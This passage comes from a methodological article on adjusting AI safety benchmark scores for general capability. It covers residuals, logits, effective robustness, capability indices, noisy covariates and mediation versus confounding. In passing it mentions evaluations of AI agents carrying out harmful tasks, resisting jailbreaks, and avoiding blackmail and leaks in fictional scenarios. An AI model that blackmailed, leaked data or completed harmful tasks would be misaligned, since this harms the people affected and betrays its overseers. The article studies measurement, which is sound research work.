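The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the number of failures. The five scores above become roughly 0, 1.0, 2.0, 2.9 and 3.9, which is nearly a straight line. The formula can't be used at exactly 0% or 100%, where the logit is infinite.

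Another option is to replace scores with ranks. This works for any curve that keeps rising, but it treats a one-point lead the same as a twenty-point lead.

The choice of scale can change which models have positive residuals, so Weon and Kang specify one for each type of score they adjust. In the example with models A to E, raw scores, logits and ranks all put the residuals in the same order because none of the safety scores is close to the ceiling.

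### Partial correlation

Two safety benchmarks may score models similarly only because both track capability. A partial correlation measures how closely the benchmarks agree after removing the effect of capability from both. The calculation fits one line predicting the first benchmark's scores from capability and another predicting the second's, then correlates the two sets of residuals.

There is also a shortcut that uses only the three ordinary correlations. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and *r*₁c and *r*₂c are their correlations with capability, then

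partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c × *r*₂c) ÷ √((1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²)).

For example, two benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 each with capability have a partial correlation of (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17. We would expect most of their apparent agreement from capability alone.

Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) use a version based on ranks. They rank the models on each of the two measures and on capability, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share. They then regress each measure's ranks on the capability ranks and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals. This avoids assuming a linear relationship between the original scores, but if the relationship between the ranks is strongly curved, the residuals can still partly depend on capability.

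### Relative corruption error

An early precedent in machine learning comes from work on image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested whether newer classifiers were better at handling noise, blur, snow and similar problems. It applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

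Their basic measure, corruption error, is a classifier's total error rate over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. The division stops the harder types of corruption from dominating the average. But a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will probably make fewer on corrupted ones too, so they also defined a relative version. For classifier *f* and corruption type *c*,

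relative corruption error = Σₛ(*E*ₛ,c(*f*) − *E*clean(*f*)) ÷ Σₛ(*E*ₛ,c(AlexNet) − *E*clean(AlexNet)),

where *E* is an error rate and the sums run over the five severities *s*. The numerator is the number of percentage points that corruption adds to the classifier's error rate, summed over severities. Averaging over the 15 types of corruption and multiplying by 100 gives AlexNet a score of 100, and lower scores are better.

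| Classifier | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, corruption error fell by almost a quarter, while relative corruption error rose slightly. Corruption raised AlexNet's average error rate from 43.5% to about 79% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%, so both rates rose by a similar number of percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" between the two. Some other classifiers improved on the relative measure, including DenseNet-121, which was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but lost less accuracy when the images were corrupted.

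Relative corruption error is a residual with the slope fixed in advance at one. It subtracts one point from corrupted error for every point of clean error, even if the trend across classifiers has a different slope. A classifier's score therefore doesn't depend on which others are in the panel, apart from AlexNet, the reference. But the metric can give bad models good scores. A classifier that got every image wrong, clean or corrupted, would have a perfect score of zero.

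Later work moved away from such metrics, as Ren and colleagues noted, but *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) still lists both the ordinary and relative versions as basic metrics of the field.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, replaced the fixed slope with a fitted one. They studied distribution shift, where the test images differ systematically from the training images. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, was a new collection of photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test. Others used video frames or objects in unusual settings.

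They illustrate the problem with two classifiers. The first has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues treat standard accuracy as a confounder in such comparisons, and define effective robustness as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)),

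where acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and *β* is the shifted accuracy that standard accuracy predicts. They fitted *β* as a straight line on logit scales, using only standard models, which nobody had designed for robustness or trained on extra data. The other models had no influence on the line, so a technique that worked could raise the effective robustness of every model that used it.

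The study covered 204 models and 213 test conditions. Standard accuracy explained most of the variation in shifted accuracy, with an *r*² of 1.00 (after rounding) for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for two other test sets and 0.83 for a fourth. On natural images, most techniques meant to improve robustness raised shifted accuracy little or not at all beyond this trend. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, the best results for highly accurate models were about 1 to 2 percentage points above the trend line, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

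Taori and colleagues also used these residuals to test whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. Among models outside the baseline, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy on images with altered colors. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, and suggest that the difference arose partly because the earlier study hadn't controlled for standard accuracy. They also used more carefully checked video data, so controlling for accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

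Effective robustness can be misleading on its own, because a technique can raise it while making the model worse on both tests. A second measure, relative robustness, is the model's accuracy on shifted images with the technique minus its accuracy without it. Models trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames. But among models built on the same ResNet-50 design, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the shifted images than the ordinary version.

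The same thing could happen with a safety score. Suppose a new technique reduces model D's capability from 70 to 50 and its safety from 78 to 70. Its residual from the original line rises from +6.4 to +11.6, even though the model is now less capable and less safe.

A logit scale can't straighten every curve, as the test set ImageNet-A also shows. It consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines to the two groups.

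### Effective robustness since 2020

Later research has used effective robustness to study what can produce a positive residual. Much of this work concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained on captioned images and had unusually high effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set as the cause, because training on random subsets of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. The paper attributes CLIP's robustness to the kind of data it was trained on.

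*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that the choice of training images strongly affected the effective robustness of CLIP models on sketches and other artistic images, but barely affected it on natural photographs. A model may therefore be above the line because it was trained on similar images, which is less impressive than coping with new ones. A model's safety residual may likewise be high because its developer trained it on material that resembles the benchmark.

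Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found a more basic problem, which is that the choice of standard test can change which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when they controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when they controlled for accuracy on a test made from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted score on the shifted test and raises its residual.

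Their solution was to control for both tests at once, replacing the line with a plane:

predicted accuracy = expit(*w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*),

where *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are fitted numbers, and expit converts a logit back into a proportion. In a similar comparison using small images, 89 ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on one shifted test when Shi and colleagues controlled for a single standard test. With two, the average fell to 0.56. The apparent advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank. For safety scores, this means that a positive residual may only show that a model did badly on the chosen capability tests.

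Some researchers now use a ratio instead of a residual. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) divides accuracy on shifted images by standard accuracy, then repeats some of its comparisons with residuals as a check. The two measures give the same ranking when models have equal standard accuracy, but can disagree otherwise. In the five-model example, Model A has the highest ratio of safety to capability, at 1.25, but a negative residual. A ratio treats safety as proportional to capability, but the fitted line in this example crosses the safety axis at 25.4 instead of zero.

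The same paper also shows that it is hard to fit a line to very similar models. Its own 24 models had standard accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, a range too narrow to determine the trend well. A panel of only the latest frontier language models could easily have the same problem.

### Residual scores for safety benchmarks

Few published studies appear to residualize AI safety benchmark scores. Most researchers who raise the issue, including Ren et al. and Sehwag et al., report correlations but don't residualize the scores.

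Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between benchmarks don't account for general capability, and suggest that future work could residualize each benchmark on the first principal component of the benchmark correlation matrix. A researcher would calculate every model's score on that component, fit a line predicting each benchmark from it, and compare the benchmarks using the residuals. However, if the matrix includes the safety benchmarks, the component will partly reflect the safety scores the researcher is trying to adjust. Calculating the component from capability benchmarks alone, as Ren and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

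The clearest example of controlling for capability in practice is by Wang and colleagues, who ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. They measure capability as the average of standardized scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then use rank partial correlations to test whether safety scores are related to other outcomes, such as success on ordinary tasks, after controlling for this average. They use the adjustment to evaluate the benchmarks, and their main table of models still gives unadjusted safety scores.

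*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes a related adjustment. It tested 10 frontier models in 10 languages and compared their accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU with the success rate of attacks on them. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so attacks succeeded less often where accuracy was higher. Subtracting the average for each model and each language changed the correlation to −0.03. This suggests that a model isn't noticeably safer in the languages where it does unusually well on MMLU. But subtracting each model's average also removes the overall differences between models, so the result can't show whether more capable models are safer.

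The residual can also reflect narrower abilities that an adjustment for general capability doesn't remove. Epoch AI found a small second component in its capability benchmarks that seemed to describe models good at acting as agents but bad at vision and mathematics. It was only borderline significant, but a difference like this could affect scores on a safety test that involves using tools.

Residualization is more common for surface features of answers, such as length. For example, Weon and Kang tested a reward model, an AI model that scores answers, on pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug. It scored the correct program higher 61.5% of the time when only the correct program had explanatory comments, but 50.7% of the time when only the buggy one did. Residualizing the scores on surface features reduced this gap from 10.8 percentage points to 3.7, and hardly changed how much higher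 the model scored correct code than buggy code.

The researchers could separate comments from correctness in that experiment because they edited the comments themselves. The results were worse on existing question-answering and language data, where surface features and quality may be related. Wherever the adjustment improved agreement with human labels on a chosen subset of these data, it reduced agreement on the full data. Safety and capability scores are closer to the existing data than to the experiment, since nobody can edit a model's capability while holding everything else fixed. Weon and Kang recommend reporting an adjusted score beside the raw one and never as a replacement for it.

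## What should stand for capability in the adjustment?

Nobody can measure general capability directly, so every residual depends on a stand-in. Researchers can use a single test, an average of several, training compute, users' votes or a public capability index. These mostly rank the same models as strongest, but a model can look safer than expected with one and less safe than expected with another.

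### Single tests and small averages

The simplest covariate is one well-known benchmark, such as MMLU or GPQA. Researchers can run it themselves under the same conditions for every model, but a short test is noisy. GPQA Diamond, a commonly used subset of GPQA, has 198 questions. If we treat these as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the score of a model that would answer 60% of the pool correctly has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 198), or about 3.5 percentage points.

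The choice between two knowledge tests, such as MMLU and GPQA, can also affect how much an adjustment removes. Wang and colleagues compared both with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge (the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records) had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. Based on the squares of these correlations, MMLU accounts for about half of the variation in the models' R-Judge ranks and GPQA for about a quarter, so adjusting for MMLU would remove about twice as much of that variation.

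Averaging MMLU and GPQA, as Wang and colleagues do in their main analyses, reduces noise but can't capture skills that neither test measures. They warn that both tests measure static knowledge, not tool use or planning. Their average had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on τ²-bench, where agents use tools to handle customer-service requests, so it leaves most of the variation in that skill unexplained. Adjusting with this average could therefore mislead on a test like AgentHarm, where agents get better safety scores for completing less of a harmful task. An agent that knows a lot but uses tools badly would get a high residual even if it tried its best to do harm.

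### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ren and colleagues (2024) measured capability with the first principal component of scores on many benchmarks, which is broader than one or two tests. But the standard calculation requires a score for every model on every benchmark, and public data have large gaps. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The data covered only 3,796 of the 50,048 possible model-benchmark pairs, or under 8%.

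The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can handle these gaps. It combines 41 benchmarks with a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, based on item response theory. Educational testers developed this theory to compare students who had taken different exams. For model *m* and benchmark *b*,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Desai and colleagues used a simpler version of this formula for individual items.

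The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. That makes it possible to compare a model that took only the old benchmark with a model that took only the new one.

The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixed two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the two models' expected scores would be 27% and 73%. The choice of points doesn't affect the residuals, because the regression line's slope and intercept adjust to match.

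Several other features of ECI do affect residuals:

- **Settings.** ECI takes each model's best result across settings such as reasoning modes, as aigazine reported. A researcher who runs a safety test with reasoning turned off would be comparing it with the capability of a stronger configuration. Papers often leave this unclear. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.
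- **Changing values.** Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has retested it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, rescales its own index when it revises the component benchmarks. This led Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, to build their own scale from the firm's benchmark scores. Values from different dates don't belong in the same regression.
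- **Perfect scores.** The formula never quite reaches 100%, so anyone fitting it has to decide how to treat a perfect score. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this decision affects the index. For comparison, Zhu counts a perfect score as 99.9%, which has a logit of 6.9. Counting it as 99% would give 4.6.
- **Test preparation.** Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open models do so more aggressively. An inflated capability value raises a model's predicted safety and lowers its residual if safety scores rise with capability.

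### Training compute

Training compute doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks, and in 2024 it predicted many safety scores about as well as the principal component did. It is now a much weaker stand-in for capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also says that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders who used those estimates would have had the wrong values for the covariate.

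*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if two models were trained two years apart with the same compute, the newer one would perform as if it had 36 times as much. A regression on compute would treat the two as equally capable, so the newer model's adjusted safety score could include gains that came from better algorithms.

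Another problem is that the usual estimate of compute, based on parameters and training tokens, covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If a safety score rose by half a point for each point of capability, adjusting for pretraining loss would leave o3 with an extra 11 points of apparent safety.

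The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Compute is still a reasonable covariate for models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, such as the Llama 2 models.

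### Why agreement between indices is not enough

Human preference ratings, such as those from LMArena, are another option. Arena ratings correlate at 0.934 with ECI across 53 models. ECI includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, which excludes Arena ratings, so the agreement doesn't come from shared data.

With a correlation this high, the choice may seem unimportant. For some purposes it is. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to know how far academic papers lag behind the best available models, so they used ECI as their main scale and the Arena and Artificial Analysis indices as checks. But a residual depends on how each covariate relates to the safety score, and a high correlation between two covariates leaves a surprising amount of room for this to differ. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.5 with ECI, its correlation with Arena ratings must lie between

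0.5 × 0.934 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.934²)),

or between 0.16 and 0.78. The adjustment could remove almost nothing or most of the variation.

The two measures also tend to agree less among models of similar capability. If a researcher kept only models with half the spread in ECI values, and the typical disagreement between the two measures stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.934 to about 0.79.

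Two scales can rank models almost identically and still lead to different conclusions. Zhu flagged six of the benchmarks that linked older and newer models on his capability scale because their scores showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing them hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But his estimate of how fast quality-adjusted prices were falling, measured in logs per year, dropped by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 when he ignored the error. His main estimate of the rate, which used a third treatment less sensitive to the change, was 0.51.

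The ranking did not show that the distances between models had changed. Regression residuals also depend on these distances. They stay the same if the whole scale stretches evenly, but they change if, say, the gaps between recent models shrink more than the gaps between older ones.

A general index can also rank models differently from an index of the skills a particular safety test requires. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI, a general index, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On Epoch AI's software engineering index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Suppose both models got the same score on a safety test for coding agents, and the trend line rose one safety point per capability point. Astra's residual would be 2 points below Fable's with the general index and 3 points above it with the software index.

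### When the covariate contains safety

Preference ratings can reflect the same behavior that a safety test is meant to measure. If users vote against models that refuse their requests, a cautious model will get a lower rating. On a test where safety scores rise with the rating, its predicted score will be too low and its residual too high, so its caution counts twice, once in the safety score and once through the covariate.

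Adjusting for a capability index can understate a safety gain if the index includes the safety benchmark under study. Suppose the index is the average of four benchmarks, one of which is the safety benchmark, and a new training method raises the safety score by 10 points and changes nothing else. The index rises by 2.5 points, and with a slope of 0.66 the predicted safety score rises by 1.65. The residual therefore rises by only 8.35 points instead of 10.

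This kind of overlap can easily happen by accident. GPQA is the reference point for Zhu's capability scale, and researchers also use it to study scalable oversight. Anyone who adjusted GPQA scores for Zhu's index would be partly predicting GPQA from itself.

Two benchmarks can also test the same skill with different items. Winogender, a test of gender bias, and WinoGrande, a common-sense test that has been part of ECI, both require working out who or what a word refers to. Sometimes the shared skill is a legitimate part of safety. A model may do well on R-Judge because it understands code and can recognize a dangerous command. Adjusting for an index that includes programming tests would remove some of this advantage, even though R-Judge is meant to test whether models recognize danger.

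### What a noisy covariate leaves behind

Even a covariate with no such overlap will remove too little if it is noisy. Let *C* be a model's true capability and *W* = *C* + *u* the measured value, where *u* is random error unrelated to capability or safety. The reliability of the covariate is the share of its variance that comes from true capability:

λ = var(*C*) ÷ (var(*C*) + var(*u*)).

Suppose safety depends on capability alone, so that *S* = *a* + *bC*. A regression of *S* on the noisy covariate has, in a large panel, the slope

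cov(*S*, *W*) ÷ var(*W*) = *b* var(*C*) ÷ (var(*C*) + var(*u*)) = λ*b*.

The fitted line is too flat. For two models whose true capabilities differ by Δ, safety differs by *b*Δ, but the line predicts an average difference of only λ*b*Δ. The remainder, (1 − λ)*b*Δ, stays in the residuals.

If the true slope is 0.66, the capability measure has a reliability of 0.8, and two models differ by 40 points in capability, the more capable model scores 26.4 points higher on safety. The adjustment removes only 21.1 of those points, leaving about 5.3 points of false residual safety. This error favors the more capable model when safety scores rise with capability, so adjusting for a noisy capability measure can still reward safetywashing. On benchmarks such as WMDP, where scores fall with capability, the error counts against the more capable model.

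A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for a small average. In the 2024 study, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If we count whatever they share as capability and everything else as error, the reliability of an average of *k* benchmarks is approximately 0.675*k* ÷ (1 + 0.675(*k* − 1)). For the same slope and gap as before:

| Benchmarks in the average | Reliability | False residual safety |
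|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 8.6 points |
| 2 | 0.81 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.8 points |
| 12 | 0.96 | 1.0 point |

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ in capability. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for ECI that are about 3 to 5 points wide for models such as o1-mini and o3, which implies standard errors of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points. With a standard error of 1.5 points, reliability is 0.98 in a broad panel where true capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.80 in a panel of similar frontier models where the standard deviation is 3.

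Psychologists have often run into this problem. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that ordinary regression with imperfectly measured covariates often finds effects that don't exist. In its simulations, the false positive rate was highest when reliability was moderate and samples were large, sometimes approaching 100%. Larger samples raise the rate because they make the estimate of the leftover effect more precise without shrinking the effect itself.

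Partial correlations have the same weakness. Suppose two safety benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with true capability and are related only through it, so they correlate 0.64 with each other. Their partial correlation controlling for true capability is zero, but controlling for a capability measure with a reliability of 0.8 gives (0.64 − 0.512) ÷ (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.26.

A researcher who knows the reliability can divide the fitted slope by it to recover the true slope. But adjusting individual models with the corrected slope carries each model's measurement error into its residual. If an index overstates a model's capability by 5 points and the slope is 0.66, the model's residual will be 3.3 points too low. Statisticians have more sophisticated corrections, but these can give different results. Zhu's estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 a year across three treatments of measurement error and two sets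 of linking benchmarks.

### Models with different training data

Adding benchmarks reduces random error, but not a bias that they all share. For example, the image classifiers that Shi and colleagues studied looked unusually robust when the standard test didn't match their training data.

The same could happen if one developer trains mainly on exam questions and another on tasks for agents. Suppose their models both have a safety score of 70. The first scores 70 on exams and 50 on agent tasks, and the second does the reverse. If the trend is *S* = 25.4 + 0.66*C* for either covariate, the exam-trained model has a residual of −1.6 and the agent-trained model one of +11.6 when exams are the covariate. With agent tasks as the covariate, the residuals swap. With the average of the two, both are +5. (Investors face a similar problem, since the choice of market index can change which fund managers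 seem skilled, as the economist Richard Roll pointed out in the 1970s.)

Controlling for two covariates separately, as Shi and colleagues did, avoids deciding how much weight each deserves, but it works poorly when the two are nearly the same. With a correlation of 0.934 between them, the standard error of each slope is about 2.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

### Checking the choice of covariate

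No covariate avoids all these problems, so researchers should check how much their results depend on the one they chose:

1. Before looking at any residuals, choose a broad index and at least one covariate closer to the skills that the safety test requires. Take all the values of each index from a single date, and match the settings of the safety test where possible.
2. Remove the safety benchmark itself, and any benchmark that shares items with it, from every covariate. Epoch AI has published the code for ECI, so researchers can refit the index without them. As a separate check, also remove benchmarks that test the same skill with different items.
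3. Report each model's residual under every covariate. If a model is above the line with one and below it with another, the data don't show whether it is unusually safe for its capability.
4. Estimate the covariate's reliability in the panel, and calculate how large a residual difference (1 − λ)*b*Δ could produce without any real difference in safety.
5. Say what the covariate omits. Wang and colleagues do this by describing each of their adjusted results as conditional on MMLU and GPQA only.

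## Can controlling for capability erase real safety gains?

An adjusted safety score could be misleading even if capability were measured perfectly. Suppose a training method makes a model safer partly by making it more capable, for example because the model gets better at noticing that a command would delete someone's files. Subtracting the effect of capability then also subtracts that part of the safety gain. This is the main objection to capability-controlled scores. Whether it holds depends on why the models differ in capability, which nobody can tell from the scores alone.

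### Capability as a mediator

Statisticians often represent causal assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly affect the second. The objection corresponds to a diagram with two routes from training to safety:

- training change → capability → safety
- training change → safety

Capability is a mediator in this diagram because the training affects safety partly by changing capability. That part of the effect is the indirect effect, the rest is the direct effect, and the two add up to the total effect.

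Suppose a training change raises capability by 10 points, each of those points adds 0.6 points of safety, and the change also adds 2 points of safety directly. Then

total effect = 10 × 0.6 + 2 = 8 points,

adjusted effect = 8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2 points.

Users get a model that is 8 points safer, but the adjusted score rises by only 2. The adjusted effect can even be negative when the total effect is positive. If the direct effect is −1, perhaps because the change makes the model slightly too persistent in trying to finish its tasks, the total effect is still +5 but the adjusted effect is −1. Anyone who treated the adjusted effect as the change in safety would reject a method that made the model safer.

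Controlling for capability can also hide safety losses on benchmarks where safety falls as capability rises, such as tests of hazardous knowledge. If each capability point lowers safety by 0.6 points, the original change has a total effect of −6 + 2 = −4, while the adjusted effect is still +2. The adjusted score would then rise even though the change made the model more dangerous.

A researcher who wants to estimate a treatment's total effect should not control for a mediator, because doing so removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call this mistake overcontrol bias in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Controlling for something the mediator affects removes some of that indirect effect. When capability is the mediator, a noisy capability index has this partial effect, because it is based on benchmark scores, which capability affects.

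The amount erased is the slope multiplied by the gain in capability, so the objection matters little where the slope is near zero. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relationship between users' ratings of models and how often the models used a forbidden tool. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, used it much less than most higher-rated models. Adjusting for the ratings would barely change such comparisons.

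### Capability as a confounder

The adjusted score can be right in a different situation with the same numbers. Suppose a developer tries a new safety technique only on its larger model, which was already 10 points more capable than the smaller one. The larger model scores 8 points higher on safety, but 6 of those points come from its size. The technique contributed the other 2, which matches the adjusted score. Capability is a confounder here because it influenced both the safety score and the choice of which model got the technique.

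A regression can't distinguish this from the mediator case. Let *c* be the raw difference in safety between models with and without the technique, *c*′ the difference after controlling for capability, *a* the difference in capability, and *b* the fitted slope of safety on capability when the regression also includes the technique. In a linear regression these always satisfy

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*,

which here is 8 = 2 + 10 × 0.6. If capability is a mediator, *ab* is the indirect effect and the technique deserves credit for it. If capability is a confounder, *ab* is bias. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) concludes that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and that only conceptual grounds can separate them. Testing more models would give a more precise estimate of *ab* without showing which interpretation is correct. That takes knowledge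 of how developers made the models.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum studied this choice long before anyone applied it to AI. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, considered observational studies, where researchers don't decide who gets the treatment. He warned that no single approach suits all of them, because adjusting for a variable measured after treatment can bias the estimate and so can leaving it out. He described two situations in which adjusting may be advisable:

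- The variable is a plausible substitute for something relevant that nobody observed before the treatment. His example is using test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. The AI equivalent is using a finished model's capability because the developer never published its capability before safety training.
- The treated and untreated groups differ a lot on the variable, although nobody would expect the treatment to have a large effect on it. If models trained to refuse dangerous requests score 10 points higher on mathematics and science, the refusal training is unlikely to be the reason.

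In both situations, Rosenbaum recommended checking how the conclusion changes under a range of assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable. This is easy to do for the example. If the technique caused a share *k* of the 10-point capability gap, its total effect is the direct effect plus 6*k*:

| Share of the capability gap that the technique caused | Total effect if the direct effect is +2 | Total effect if the direct effect is −1 |
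|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| A quarter | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Half | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| All | +8.0 | +5.0 |

With a direct effect of −1, the technique improves safety overall if it caused more than a sixth of the capability gap, or about 1.7 points. A developer may be able to judge whether that is plausible even without knowing exactly how much the technique contributed. The calculation assumes that 0.6 is the true effect of a capability point on safety, and there are good reasons to doubt slopes estimated from existing models.

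### Release date and safety effort

One of these reasons is the confounder that shash42, a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out: newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work. The diagram for this case is

- later release → more capability
- later release → more safety work → safety

with no arrow from capability to safety at all. Capability and safety would still rise together. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by choosing a panel with more models that had undergone safety interventions.

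Confounding of this kind can erase the results of deliberate safety work. Suppose each point of capability by itself adds 0.2 points of safety, and developers do enough extra safety work on each new generation of models to add another 4 points for every 10 points of capability. The fitted slope is then 0.6. A new model that is 10 points more capable and has had the usual extra work gains 6 points of safety, as the line predicts, so its residual doesn't change even though the extra work added 4 of those points. A model with the same capability and no extra work gains 2 points, and its residual falls by 4. The residuals correctly show which developer did more safety work, but doing the usual amount doesn't raise a model's residual.

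Residualization can also shrink the measured effect of a technique if more capable models use it more often. The line then picks up part of the technique's effect and treats it as an effect of capability. If the researcher fits a line to the whole panel and afterwards compares the average residuals of models with and without the technique, the difference is

direct effect × (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between capability and use of the technique. With a correlation of 0.7, a direct effect of 2 points shows up as about 1. Fitting the line only to models without the technique avoids this, as does including the technique in the regression alongside capability.

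One of the post's authors, adamk, replied to the commenter that the method makes most sense for models of the same class, meaning models made with the same mix of techniques, or even for models from one family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this more. The authors had expected, for instance, that training on human feedback would tie truthfulness more closely to capability. They found differences between base and chat models, but these were smaller and less consistent than expected.

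The evidence is mixed on how much of the relationship between capability and safety scores comes from safety effort, and it differs between benchmarks. Capability probably raises TruthfulQA scores. Meta tested its Llama 2 models before safety fine-tuning, and the larger ones still scored higher, a difference that safety work can't explain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed far longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse that worked across many requests in one system than in the other. Six months of ordinary capability growth is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and a difference in safeguards is a much more likely cause.

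Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between capability and safety within each developer's models, which should remove some of the differences in safety effort. They used one test of how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and another of how well models resisted jailbreak prompts. For the six developers with at least four models each, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 on the first test and +0.26 on the second. If greater capability reliably made models safer in these ways, we would expect more consistently positive correlations.

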